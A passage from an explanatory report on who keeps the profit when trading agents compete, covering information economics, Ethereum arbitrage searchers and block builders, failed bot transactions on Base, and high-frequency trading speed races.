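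The estimate supports the view that competition usually passes gains on, but it is an average over very different industries. A drug company with a patent may keep far more than 2.2%, and the inventor of a better way to stack shelves may keep nothing. Profits also change for many reasons besides innovation, so a small share is hard to isolate. Nordhaus did not trace who received the other 98%. Customers probably got most of it, but workers and imitators may have got some.

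Unlike Nordhaus's innovators, most owners of agents rent an invention that their rivals can also rent. That suggests they will keep even less of the gain, unless they own something scarce. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER's summary of the 2004 study it published, suggests that the technology bubble of the late 1990s may have grown partly because investors overestimated how much of the gain innovators could keep.

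### Why finding information must still pay

Traders don't have customers the way accountants do, but other people can gain from their competition. If agents find relevant news faster and trade on it, prices become more accurate, and someone who buys a share without researching it is less likely to overpay. Prices can only become so accurate, because somebody has to pay for the research.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows why prices can't reflect everything that traders could pay to find out. If they did, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so everyone would stop paying. But then prices would reflect no research, and the first trader to do some could profit.

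In their model, the return on an asset has a part that traders can learn by paying a cost c and a part that nobody can predict. Traders who don't pay see only the price. A high price may mean that informed traders have good news, or just that little of the asset is for sale, so the price reveals some of the information but not all of it. As more traders pay, it reveals more, and being informed becomes less of an advantage. Traders stop switching when both groups are equally well off after the cost of the information. At that point,

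share of the information that the price does not reveal = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part they can learn divided by the variance of the part they can't. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price leaves about 11% of the information unrevealed. Halving c, the cost of information, reduces this to about 5%. So if agents make research cheaper, prices become more accurate, and the advantage from doing the research shrinks along with its cost.

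The amount of random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula. More randomness hides the informed traders' knowledge better, which makes research more profitable. But Grossman and Stiglitz found that the higher profit attracts enough new informed traders to make the price exactly as informative as before.

Suppose research costs a trading firm $1 million a year. The research has to increase the firm's trading income by about $1 million, or the firm would stop doing it. This extra income, called the gross return, therefore has to stay above zero as long as research costs anything. After paying for the research, though, the firm may be no better off than one that did none. If agents reduce the cost to $200,000, more firms can afford the research, and competition reduces the extra income to about $200,000 as well.

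Agents can therefore earn a large gross return without being profitable, and they can be useful even if their net return is zero. The net return is zero in the model, where all traders pay the same for information. A firm that can do the research for $200,000 while its rivals pay $1 million could keep most of the difference.

The model is less useful for judging whether other people benefit, since Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether more informative prices make society better off. They also found that when information becomes very cheap, nearly everyone has it, so traders agree about the asset's value and have little reason to trade. Even the best agent would then have few trades to profit from.

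### Where the two cases disagree

The equations in both cases can be correct at the same time, because they start from different assumptions about the rivals, the prize and the people who receive the payments. Which assumptions fit a particular market depends on facts such as these:

- Who keeps the money? An agent's owner, a customer, and the owner of a scarce asset such as data could each end up with most of the gain.
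- Does competition use up resources? A bid transfers money to someone who can spend it again, but a second network built only to beat the first takes labour and equipment that could have made something else.
- Do low margins last? They may recover if weaker rivals leave or one firm builds a lead that the others can't copy.
- Do scores from tests of a single agent carry over to markets with rivals? The agent that does best alone may not be the one that earns the most when others react to it.
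- Do agents collude? If they keep prices high or avoid bidding against each other, their owners keep more of the gain and customers get less.
- How much paid work is a contest? If most of it is closer to repairing a website than to arbitrage, the models of contests apply to only a small part of the economy.

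## Who keeps the money when arbitrage bots compete on Ethereum

Ethereum's public record shows what each searcher paid to get its trades into a block, so researchers can follow much of the money from an arbitrage and check whether competition leaves searchers with any of it. The largest category of arbitrage is between a pool on Ethereum and a centralized exchange such as Binance, which matches its customers' buy and sell orders. Because only the pool trade appears on the blockchain, researchers have to estimate what the searcher got on the exchange.

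### One arbitrage from start to finish

*Empirical Analysis of Cross Domain CEX &lt;&gt; DEX Arbitrage on Ethereum* (Colin, 2023) describes a real trade from mid-2023. ETH, Ethereum's own currency, was selling for about $1,896.68 on Binance. A searcher bought 92.70 ETH from a pool at an average price of $1,888.57, paying 175,070 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. That ETH would have sold for $175,822 on Binance, $752 more than it cost.

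The searcher buys from the pool first because that half of the trade is less certain. A rival may offer the builder more, or another builder's block may win. In either case the searcher normally pays nothing, though failed attempts cost money on some cheaper blockchains. If the purchase goes through, the searcher holds ETH whose price could fall at any moment, so it quickly hedges by selling the same amount on Binance.

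Colin didn't report what this searcher paid the builder, so the table uses an assumed payment of 66% of the searcher's gain after the exchange's fee. Wintermute, a leading searcher, paid about that share over the next year and a half.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sale of 92.70 ETH on Binance | +$175,822 |
| Purchase from the pool | −$175,070 |
| Binance's fee, at its lowest rate | −$30 |
| Payment to the builder (assumed) | −$476 |
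| Left for the searcher, before Ethereum's network fee | $246 |

The searcher has to set the builder's payment before it knows what price it will get on Binance. In this example, it would lose its entire $246 if the price of ETH fell by $2.65, or 0.14%. Its gain also depends heavily on the exchange's fee, which the table sets at 0.01725%. A reader of Colin's post pointed out that Binance charges 0.1%, which would come to $176 on this trade.

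The builder then passes some of its $476 on to the validator.

### Estimating the half that nobody can see

In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) looked for trades like this one made between August 2023 and March 2025. They selected transactions that never appeared in Ethereum's public queue, that were the first in their block to trade with a pool in a given direction, and that exchanged two tokens also listed on Binance. After removing other known kinds of MEV, they had 8.7 million probable arbitrages. Twenty-three searchers accounted for 99% of the volume. The researchers identify two large searchers, Wintermute and SCP, and give the others invented names such as Kayle and Shen.

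To estimate what a searcher earned, Wu and colleagues had to work out when it usually hedged. They valued its trades at Binance's prices every half second, from one second before the block was due until ten seconds after. For most searchers, the typical gain peaked and then shrank. The researchers took the peak as the moment when the searcher began to hedge, because its own trades would then push the price against it. SCP's peak came half a second after the block was due, and Wintermute's came 1.5 seconds after. They valued each trade at Binance's price at that searcher's peak time, then subtracted exchange and network fees.

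Four searchers had no clear peak, so they are excluded from the estimate. The other 19 made 7,203,560 arbitrages and earned an estimated $233.8 million in revenue on $241.7 billion of trades, or about ten cents per $100 traded.

Because the gains are so thin, small errors matter. Wu and colleagues value trades at the time that looks best on average, and at the midpoint between Binance's buying and selling prices. They also ignore losses from a searcher's own hedge moving the price. They therefore describe their figures as upper bounds. If hedging cost one cent more per $100 than they assumed, the searchers would have earned about $24 million less, more than a quarter of their estimated profit. The profit figures also leave out staff, computers and the cost of holding large stocks of tokens. But some builders may privately return part of what searchers pay them, which would make the real profits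 higher.

### How searchers and builders split the revenue

The table shows the six searchers with the highest estimated revenue, in millions of dollars. The margin is the share of a trade's revenue that the searcher kept after paying the builder.

| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | 71.4 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 20.9% |
| SCP | 71.1 | 57.4 | 13.7 | 18.5% |
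| Kayle | 28.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 27.9% |
| Shen | 18.1 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 53.2% |
| Lucian | 10.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 45.8% |
| Galio | 9.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 31.7% |
| Other 13 | 23.9 | 8.5 | 15.6 | |
| All 19 | 233.6 | 143.7 | 90.1 | |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's rounded figures, so they don't add up exactly. They show that builders received about 61% of the revenue and searchers kept about 39%. According to the limit that Mamageishvili and colleagues derived, searchers would have kept nothing if every opportunity had attracted two of them who could exploit it equally well. Either the searchers differed from each other, or they often had an opportunity to themselves, or the estimate of their profit is too high. All three are probably true to some extent.

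The two largest searchers kept a relatively small share of their revenue. Wu and colleagues call searchers neutral if they spread their trades among several builders, and most of these had median margins between 30% and 70%. Shen, a neutral searcher, made almost as much profit as SCP from a quarter of the revenue. Based on totals calculated from the paper's figures, neutral searchers paid builders 37% of their revenue, while the six searchers that sent most of their trades to a single builder paid 70%.

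Part of the difference comes from what the searchers traded. The leaders dealt mainly in ETH and other major tokens, where they typically gained less than 0.1% per trade. Several of the smaller searchers concentrated on obscure tokens and typically gained between 0.2% and 1.2%. This fits the earlier prediction that an agent can earn more by looking where its rivals don't. But some of these high margins are probably exaggerated, because selling even a modest amount of an obscure token can move its price, which makes the estimates for these tokens the least reliable.

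Although Wintermute's median margin was only 21%, it kept 34% of its total revenue, which suggests that it kept a larger share of its most valuable trades. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) recall in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I* that their firm earlier estimated searchers' margins at roughly 10% on average and up to 30% on the largest opportunities, which is the same pattern with lower figures.

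Another approach also hints that searchers may keep less than 39%. Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026), in *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, used a mathematical model to estimate the arbitrage profit available in one large pool over 17 days in September 2025. Older models, which assume that prices move smoothly, predicted only $48 a day. But prices sometimes jump, which can open a large gap before anyone has time to trade. Including jumps raised the estimate to $1,454 a day. Traders in the pool paid builders roughly $2,030 a day, so the researchers suspect that competition forces searchers to hand over most of their gains.

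That comparison can't show what searchers keep, because the $2,030 includes payments for other kinds of trade and the $1,454 comes from a model. It also covers only one pair of popular tokens, for which competition is likely to be strong. The study is more useful for checking the size of the market. The model predicts $3.7 million of arbitrage trades a day in this pool, but only about $2.0 million were identified using rules similar to those of Wu and colleagues. The rules may therefore miss many trades. If so, the true revenue was well above $233.8 million, although searchers and builders could still have split it in the same proportions.

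### Why the number of searchers fell

Of the 23 searchers that Wu and colleagues followed, 14 were still active after October 2024 and 11 in early 2025. By then Wintermute, SCP and Kayle took about 90% of the value, even though the daily number of arbitrages had grown about sevenfold since the summer of 2023. If anyone could enter this market on equal terms, new searchers should instead have kept arriving until none of them made a profit.

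Small searchers left the market despite high margins. A high margin on a few trades doesn't bring in much money. One searcher, Caitlyn, had a median margin of 69% and made an estimated $186,000 over the whole period, before paying for staff or equipment. That might not cover the salary of one experienced engineer.

The leaders also have advantages that rivals couldn't get by building a better bot. Rosenmayr and Samadi mention speed, stocks of tokens and lower exchange fees. The fees alone could keep some rivals out. If a leader gains less than 0.1% on a typical trade after paying Binance a 0.01725% fee, a rival that pays 0.1% would make little or nothing on the same trade.

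Arbitrage between two pools on Ethereum gives some support to this explanation. A searcher can borrow the money it needs and repay it within the same transaction, so it doesn't need much capital. It also doesn't need an exchange account. Rosenmayr and Samadi find that no searcher regularly dominates this market.

A leading searcher can still lose its position to a new entrant, but the market may stay concentrated. In the first three months of 2026, Wintermute accounted for about 70% of what searchers paid builders for arbitrage with centralized exchanges. A searcher whose owner is unknown then drew level with Wintermute, and by the summer the two together accounted for 83% of these payments.

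The market for sandwich attacks suggests that one strong rival may be enough to reduce a leader's profit. In a sandwich attack, a bot buys a token just before another user's purchase and sells it just after, which leaves the user with a worse price. A bot called jaredfromsubway had dominated this business for years when a serious competitor appeared in 2026. Within four weeks, jaredfromsubway's payments to block builders per dollar traded roughly tripled. Rosenmayr and Samadi think the competitor may have caused the increase, though other things could have changed in those weeks.

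### When the searcher has its own builder

Wintermute had its own builder, rsync, and SCP had beaverbuild. When their own builder included their trades in a block, the two searchers paid it nearly 90% of their revenue. In the table, this money counts as a payment to builders, but some of it stayed within the searcher's own group.

SCP has a good reason to pay its own builder, beaverbuild, so much. With SCP's best trades in its block, beaverbuild can offer the validator more, which makes the block more likely to win and SCP's trades more likely to get onto the chain. Beaverbuild keeps whatever it doesn't need for its bid.

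Wu and colleagues estimate that beaverbuild made $66.7 million as a builder during the study. Together, beaverbuild and SCP, which made $13.7 million, earned about $80 million, though some of that came from other people's transactions rather than SCP's arbitrage. Rsync made $9.7 million, which brings its total with Wintermute to $34 million. Wintermute kept more than SCP as a searcher, but SCP and beaverbuild together made more than twice as much as Wintermute and rsync.

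Wintermute's low margins seem to have been partly a choice. By June 2024 its median margin had fallen below 10%, apparently because it was giving rsync more money to bid against beaverbuild and a third large builder, Titan. Rsync's share of blocks still fell, to less than 5% by September, and Wintermute's margin then recovered quickly. Its margin was therefore a measure of competition between builders as well as between searchers.

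Titan had no searcher of its own, but it probably had a deal with the searcher Kayle. From June to September 2024, Titan's share of all blocks and the share of arbitrage that Kayle placed in them had a correlation of 0.74. Some correlation would appear even without a deal, because Kayle can only trade in Titan's blocks when Titan wins. Another searcher, Graves, provides a stronger hint of private arrangements. It sent all its trades to Titan and paid $353,000 for them, about twice its estimated revenue. Unless that estimate is badly wrong, Graves was either losing money on purpose or getting some of its payment back.

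### How much reaches the validators

Builders pass on most of what they receive to validators. *Information and Market Power in DeFi Intermediation* (Azar, Casillas and Farboodi, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, analyzed 3.9 million blocks from September 2022 to September 2024. The average block brought in 0.14 ETH, and the validator got more than 85% of it. If builders passed on arbitrage payments at that rate, about $39 of each $100 in arbitrage revenue would go to searchers, $52 to validators and $9 to builders.

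Builders probably keep more than $9, because so much of this arbitrage is private. Like searchers, builders bid away the value of any transaction their rivals also have, but a builder with exclusive access to a valuable transaction only needs to outbid the builder of the next-best block.

Azar and colleagues tested this by comparing builders' shares with the value of the private and public transactions in each block. A simple comparison could be misleading because a builder decides which transactions to include and how much to bid at the same time, so they looked at changes caused by hacks and two financial crises, which altered the transaction mix for reasons unrelated to any particular bid. They estimate that a 1% increase in private value raises the builder's share by about 0.57 percentage points, for example from 15% to 15.57%.

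The size of this effect is uncertain. Judging by the report's summary statistics, the researchers probably used the logarithm of one plus the value in ETH. If so, raising the share by 0.57 points takes about 0.01 ETH of extra private value, far more than a 1% increase in a typical block. An ordinary regression gives an effect only a quarter as large. Besides changing the mix of transactions, a crisis might change how aggressively builders bid. But under both methods, builders keep more when they have more private transactions.

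Exclusive transactions, which are sent only to certain builders, are a large part of builders' business. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, sorted transactions by the program that received them, then looked for programs whose payments went unusually often to particular builders. Between September 2023 and August 2025, the 75 programs they found supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (2025) attributes 87% of the value of winning blocks to exclusive transactions, but it covers only 22 blocks and counts every unidentified transaction as exclusive.

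Exclusive deals make it hard to start a new builder, because searchers prefer builders that win often, and a builder needs valuable transactions from searchers to win often. Zhang and colleagues found that Titan's and beaverbuild's market shares at first moved closely with their income from exclusive deals, but that the connection later weakened. This suggests that an established builder can hold its position even when this income varies.

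*The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) gives the most recent figures. Their firm, Greenfield, has invested in Titan's parent company, but anyone can check the figures against the public blockchain. Between the start of 2024 and the summer of 2026, validators received $1.36 billion and builders kept $404 million, about 23% of the total. About $34 million of the builders' money came from one accident in March 2026, when a user exchanged $50 million of tokens for about $35,000.

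The builders' share has been rising. In many weeks of 2026 they kept more than $35 for every $100 that validators received. Titan built about half of the blocks but took 80% to 85% of the money that builders kept. Its main rivals had withdrawn, Rsync by closing in December 2025 and beaverbuild by giving up its own system to join BuilderNet, in which several operators share transactions. SCP stayed with BuilderNet, and its share of arbitrage payments fell to about 5% in early 2026. Wintermute moved to Titan and did much better. Access to the strongest builder probably helped, though Wintermute's bot may also have been better.

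These figures show what builders hold at the end of a block, before they send any rebates to searchers and others who supply transactions. Rosenmayr and Samadi believe such rebates are common and growing. Some of the $404 million may therefore have gone back to searchers, whose profits would then be higher than they appear on the blockchain.

### The data that would settle who profits

The missing information mostly exists, but the firms keep it private. These records would help most:

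- **Searchers' trades on centralized exchanges.** Actual prices and fees would replace the estimated hedge, which could easily be wrong by enough to change the total profit by tens of millions of dollars.
- **Rebates and contracts.** These would show how much of a searcher's payment the builder really kept.
- **Losing bids.** Builders know how many searchers tried to take each opportunity and what the runner-up offered. If the winner usually paid only slightly more than the runner-up, its remaining profit would be a good measure of its advantage.
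- **Running costs.** A searcher that keeps $10 million after paying builders could still lose money if its engineers, servers and stocks of tokens cost $12 million. Accounts from searchers that closed would matter as much as those from the survivors.

Even with all these records, researchers would need a measure of how good the bots were. None of these studies has one, so they can show how searchers and builders divided the money, but not how the division changed as the bots improved. Researchers could find out by comparing bids and profits just before and just after every searcher gained access to the same better tool.

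## Whether the lost profit is passed on or used up

Suppose a searcher makes $100 from a price gap on Ethereum and pays a builder $80 to include the trade. The searcher keeps $20, and the builder or the validator can spend the other $80. Now suppose the searcher pays the builder nothing but spends $80 on servers and electricity that only help it arrive before its rivals. The searcher still keeps $20, but society as a whole is poorer because the equipment and power could have been used for something useful.

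Whether lost profit is passed on or used up matters for forecasting living standards, but not for forecasting what agents will earn for their owners. Many costs involve both. A trading firm that rents space beside an exchange's computers pays partly for power and cooling, which the competition uses up, and partly for the location itself, which is a transfer to the exchange.

### Learning something a moment early

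In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why people may spend too much on information. He distinguished discovery, which is learning something that would otherwise stay unknown, from foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will soon know.

Suppose a trader hears about a frost in Brazil an hour before the news comes out and buys $1 million of coffee from people who haven't heard. If the price then rises by 10%, the trader gains $100,000 and the sellers miss out on the same amount. The trade produces no extra coffee, but the trader would still have paid almost $100,000 for that hour's lead.

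Early news can be valuable to everyone if it leaves time to act. With several months' warning of a shortage, coffee roasters could stretch their stocks and growers elsewhere could try to produce more. A lead of a few millionths of a second doesn't give anybody time to change what they make or consume. An agent that reacts to a public price slightly faster than its rivals has only foreknowledge, whereas one that works out from a company's accounts that the company is in trouble may have discovered something.

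### A billion failed attempts

Base is a cheap, fast network that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase runs on top of Ethereum. Bots on both networks look for price gaps between pools. Builders on Ethereum usually leave losing bids out of the block, but on Base the losing attempts go into the block, and every computer that keeps a full copy of the network has to run them. These networks measure computation in units called gas and charge a fee for each unit.

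In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) counted 21.4 million successful and 985.6 million failed arbitrages between pools on Base from June 2025 to February 2026, or about 46 failures for each success. The failures used 20.9% of all the gas on Base, while the successes used 1.3%. The number of failures is probably higher, because the count leaves out bots that never succeeded.

Most of the failures came from one type of bot. Some bots find a trade on their own computers and send a transaction that makes exactly that trade. Others, called scanners here, send a small program that reads the prices in dozens of pools when it runs and trades only if it finds a gap. Scanners made 23% of the successful arbitrages and 95% of the failed attempts. They failed about 190 times for each success, compared with about three times for the other bots.

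Scanning makes sense for a bot's owner because transactions waiting to enter a block on Base are private, so a bot can't see the purchase that is about to open a price gap. By the time the block is public, another bot has usually closed the gap. The only way to close it first is to have a transaction already waiting in the same block.

Scanners also paid very low fees, averaging 0.000253 ETH per success with all their failures included. With ETH at $3,000, that is 76 cents per success, or about 0.4 cents per attempt. If the averages that Wu and Öz report for each type of bot apply to all of that type's successes, the whole group paid roughly $7 million in fees over nine months.

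That $7 million in fees goes to the operator of Base, so it is a transfer, like a searcher's payment to a builder. The waste is the computing that the failed attempts use up, which could cost more or less than the fees.

*MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025), by Flashbots, a company that develops software for MEV markets, shows how much computing a small profit can take. It examines a bot that made 12 cents on one arbitrage and paid 2 cents in fees. For each success, the bot failed about 350 times and used 132 million units of gas, while a simple arbitrage needs about 200,000. If each failure cost 0.4 cents, 350 of them would cost $1.40, so the bot would need some wins much larger than 12 cents to cover its costs.

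### How many attempts a prize attracts

Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, offer a simple model of why there are so many attempts. Suppose a prize of value r appears at a random point in a block that also contains S attempts to find it. The first attempt after that point wins. The prize is equally likely to fall in any of the S + 1 gaps before, between and after the attempts, and nobody gets it if it falls after the last one. Each attempt can therefore expect

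r / (S + 1)

If an attempt costs k in fees and anyone can join, bots add attempts until the expected winnings equal the cost. This happens at

S = r/k − 1

For a prize of 50 cents and a fee of half a cent per attempt, the bots make 99 attempts. They pay 49.5 cents in fees and win 49.5 cents on average, so they make no profit.

Doubling the fee to one cent reduces the number of attempts to 49. The bots still pay 49 cents in total and make nothing, but the network does half as much computing. A higher fee therefore turns waste into a transfer but leaves the bots' owners no better or worse off. Better software that halved the gas per attempt would roughly double the number of attempts, just as cheaper effort does in Tullock's contest.

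Actual searchers may do better than the model predicts. Flashbots traced the profits of the largest bots on Base and found that two operators were responsible for more than 80% of the failed attempts, which suggests that entry is not very easy. In an online discussion of their paper, Wu and Öz said that searchers seem to make a large surplus and pay only a small part of it to the network. If they are right, competition on Base uses up a lot of computing but not most of the profit.

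### Why estimates range from a fifth to more than half

Other researchers have published much higher figures than Wu and Öz's 20.9%. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) attributed 51% of gas on Base to arbitrage bots in the first quarter of 2025. The figure was 55% on Optimism, a similar network, and only 7% on Arbitrum, where fees were higher and blocks came faster. Flashbots reported that failed searches regularly took over half of the gas on Base, Optimism and a third network, Unichain.

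The table compares the estimates for Base.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | February 2025 | Transactions that check prices at least four times and move no tokens | 56% |
| Solmaz and colleagues | January to March 2025 | All transactions by arbitrage contracts, including successes | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues | Late November to early December 2025 | All transactions by contracts that search often and rarely trade | 27% |
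| Wu and Öz | June 2025 to February 2026 | Failed attempts by bots that also completed arbitrages | 21% |

The definitions explain only a small part of the difference. Solmaz and colleagues include successful trades, for example, but their figure would still be about 48% without those trades. Wang and colleagues also count bots that search for loans to liquidate, which Wu and Öz leave out.

The dates matter more. Wang and colleagues applied one definition throughout and found that the share peaked above 50% in early 2025, fell to about a third by that summer, and was mostly below 10% from March to June 2026. Wu and Öz's 21% is an average over much of that decline. In their first few weeks of data, scanners' failures alone used between a third and nearly half of the gas. The studies therefore agree fairly well, and "over half" is out of date as a current figure for Base.

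Before the decline, extra capacity had mostly led to more wasted searching. Flashbots found that failed searches absorbed almost all the capacity that Base added between November 2024 and February 2025. In Wang and colleagues' data from 2024 to 2026, a 1% increase in the network's gas target was associated with a 1.64% increase in the gas used by searching. Other things also changed over those years, so capacity may not explain the whole increase.

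### Fewer bots but just as many failures

In July 2025, Base began publishing parts of each block every fifth of a second, instead of a whole block every two seconds. The early parts have less room, so a transaction that reads dozens of pools often has to wait for a later one. A lighter transaction can then take the profit first.

Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after. The number of scanners fell from 782 to 157. Those that disappeared had read pool data the most, typically 57 times in a successful transaction before it traded. The few dozen scanners active in both periods reduced their typical number of reads from 39 to 12. Some of the exits would probably have happened anyway, because a boom in AI-themed tokens was already fading.

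The total number of failed attempts by scanners still rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, because the remaining bots each made about four times as many attempts per week as the average scanner had before. Searching took up less of the network later, after a few extremely active bots left or cut back.

New opportunities for profit also drew scanners back. In the four weeks when two tokens launched in September 2025, 464 scanners appeared that were active at no other time. Together they made about 186,000 successful arbitrages and 106 million failed attempts, or nearly 570 failures per success. One would expect this if anyone can compete cheaply, although many of the newcomers may have lost money.

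Base then made each attempt more expensive by introducing a minimum fee per unit of gas in December 2025 and raising it 25-fold by late February. Scanners fell from 22% of active bots to 8%. Bots that failed often tended to leave unless their successful trades were large enough to cover the failures. Unlike the change in July, the higher fees did not make the surviving scanners read fewer pools.

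Wang and colleagues found that searching's share of gas fell from 27% to about 10% over the same period. The amount of gas it used fell by 40% after the first step and 55% after the second, while other people's use of the network grew. That amount then rose after the next two steps, possibly because volatile prices created more arbitrage, and fell by 20% after the last. Fees probably caused much of the overall decline, but the data can't precisely separate their effect from that of market changes.

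### Paying to be first

High-frequency traders compete mainly by investing in speed before a race begins. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) shows how these races can continue even when all firms see the same news at the same time and have equally good equipment. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so it has to handle one firm's message before the others.

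In a simplified version of their model, five equally fast firms trade the same stock. One posts quotes, and the other four try to trade against them. A hundred times a day, public news makes the quoted price out of date, and the first firm to trade at the old price gains $10. Each of the five firms comes first in a fifth of the races, so each of the four trading against the quotes makes $200 a day.

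The firm that posts the quotes cancels in time in 20 races and loses $10 in each of the other 80, or $800 in total. It could make $200 by joining the other four firms, so it will keep posting quotes only if it earns at least $1,000 from the spread, the difference between the prices at which it buys and sells. Ordinary investors pay that $1,000, and the five firms end up with $200 each.

If investors pay $1,000 a day to the firms in these races and being fast costs each firm $100 a day, more firms will join until there are ten. Each then makes $100 a day from the races and spends it all on speed. The whole $1,000 goes on equipment and engineers whose work doesn't change how often any firm wins.

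Budish and colleagues tested this idea on the price gaps between a futures contract on the S&P 500 index in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Faster trading closed the gaps sooner, so the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

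The spending can be large compared with the time saved. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private project from 2010 that cost $300 million. The project, a cable between Chicago and the New York area, cut a message's round trip by about three milliseconds. Microwave links overtook it within a few years.

### Two billion messages to find the losers

Ordinary market data doesn't show how many firms raced for a price, because a failed attempt produces no trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including the exchange's replies to firms that were too late to trade or cancel. The roughly 2.2 billion messages cover the 350 largest British companies.

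The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading.

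The top six firms had 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They did most of the trading against outdated quotes, and more than half of the quotes they traded against came from other firms.

An average race was worth about £2. Across the market, profits from races came to about 42 pence for every £10,000 traded, or roughly £60 million a year in Britain. If the same rate applied to stock exchanges around the world, races would have been worth about $4.8 billion in 2018.

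This global figure is much less certain than the British one. It assumes that other exchanges resemble London's, and it depends on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race. Other reasonable assumptions give between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The figure also leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, so the total for all markets could be higher.

Aquilina and colleagues did not measure how much firms spent competing for the $5 billion. With free entry, as in the ten-firm example, firms would spend about $5 billion. But six firms won most of the races, so they may have had advantages that let them keep part of the money as profit. Exchanges also receive some of it through fees for fast connections and data.

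### What investors gained from automation

Besides competing in speed races, computers have replaced people who matched buyers and sellers by hand, and they can update thousands of prices at very little cost. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automatic quotes in 2003 and reported in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies. This is fairly strong evidence that investors benefited, because shares switched to the new system at different times and the researchers could compare them.

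Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move to electronic markets made trading cheaper overall, but they point out that most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms were not yet competing over millionths of a second then, so the savings aren't evidence that investors needed the later races.

In the London data, investors paid a spread of just over £3 per £10,000 traded. Market makers needed about 50 pence of that to cover their losses in races. Without the races, investors could have paid about 17% less if market makers had passed on the whole saving. The estimate ranges from 7% to 42% under other definitions of a race. An investor in 2015 could easily have been much better off than one in 1990 and still have paid too much because of the races.

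More generally, if all the firms in a market adopt agents, customers may benefit from the agents' routine work even while the firms waste money trying to outdo each other.

### Charging for attempts or removing the race

A minimum fee works best when the waste comes from many cheap attempts. It is easy to introduce, and other users of Base barely notice it. At the minimum fee Base reached in February 2026, transferring a token worth a dollar cost about 0.04 cents with ETH at $1,700. A commenter in the discussion of Wu and Öz's paper suggested raising the minimum tenfold, which would bring the cost to about 0.4 cents.

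Wu and Öz agreed that this would probably eliminate scanning, and with it about 95% of the failures in their data. But bots that find trades on their own computers would still fail whenever a rival took the trade first, and these failures could increase if former scanners switched to that approach. The fee also would not reduce what searchers spend on their own computers.

Budish and colleagues proposed a different remedy for stock exchanges, called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at a single price. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $100.00 when news raises its value to $100.10. The market maker would usually have time to cancel the offer. If it didn't, the firms that wanted the share would have to outbid each other, pushing the price close to $100.10. The market maker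 would keep most of the 10 cents and could then charge investors a narrower spread.

A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that would happen one time in 10,000, so few firms would pay much for the advantage. Investors would wait slightly longer for their trades, which would hardly matter to most of them. The 17% saving was calculated from ordinary trading, however, and a real exchange that switched might save investors more or less.

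Flashbots favors an auction for networks like Base as well. Secure hardware would let searchers see waiting transactions without being able to trade ahead of them, and searchers would then bid for the place immediately after each one. Flashbots develops such technology, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but evidence from Ethereum offers some support. Solmaz and colleagues found that 96% of arbitrage bots' transactions with pools on Ethereum completed a trade, compared with 6% on Base. Higher fees on Ethereum probably explain part of that gap.

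Selling priority doesn't always prevent failures. Arbitrum auctions access to a faster lane, and Wu and Öz cite evidence that about 22% of the transactions sent through it still fail. The auction winner gets a head start, but its transactions can still arrive too late or after the price has changed.

Both remedies would leave the owners of similar agents with little profit. An auction would pass more of the money to market makers, users or the network, and a fee would pass it to the network's operator.

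### The costs nobody has published

Trading firms don't publish what they spend on winning races. A useful account would separate spending on engineers, chips and microwave links from the fees firms pay to exchanges, since only part of those fees covers real resources. It would also have to separate spending on speed from spending that improves a firm's prices, even though the same engineer may work on both.

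For Base, the missing number is the cost of processing a unit of gas on all the computers that follow the network. Wang and colleagues include this cost in their model but don't estimate it, and they leave out what searchers spend on their own equipment. The processing cost appears significant. Several companies that make blockchain data searchable, including Etherscan, said they would stop offering free access to Base's data because handling so many transactions was expensive.

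Even a rough estimate of what competitors spent would help show how much of the lost profit was used up. The billion failed attempts on Base wasted about $100,000 in nine months if each cost a hundredth of a cent to process, or about $10 million if each cost one cent. Firms in the speed races could have spent anything from a small part of the $5 billion to more than all of it.

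## Whether trading profits stay low

If competition permanently removes the profit from better trading software, firms' earnings should fall as rivals catch up and then stay low. High-frequency trading firms' revenue from US shares fell steeply after the 2008 financial crisis, but by 2025 some of the largest of these firms were earning more than ever.

### The decline after 2009

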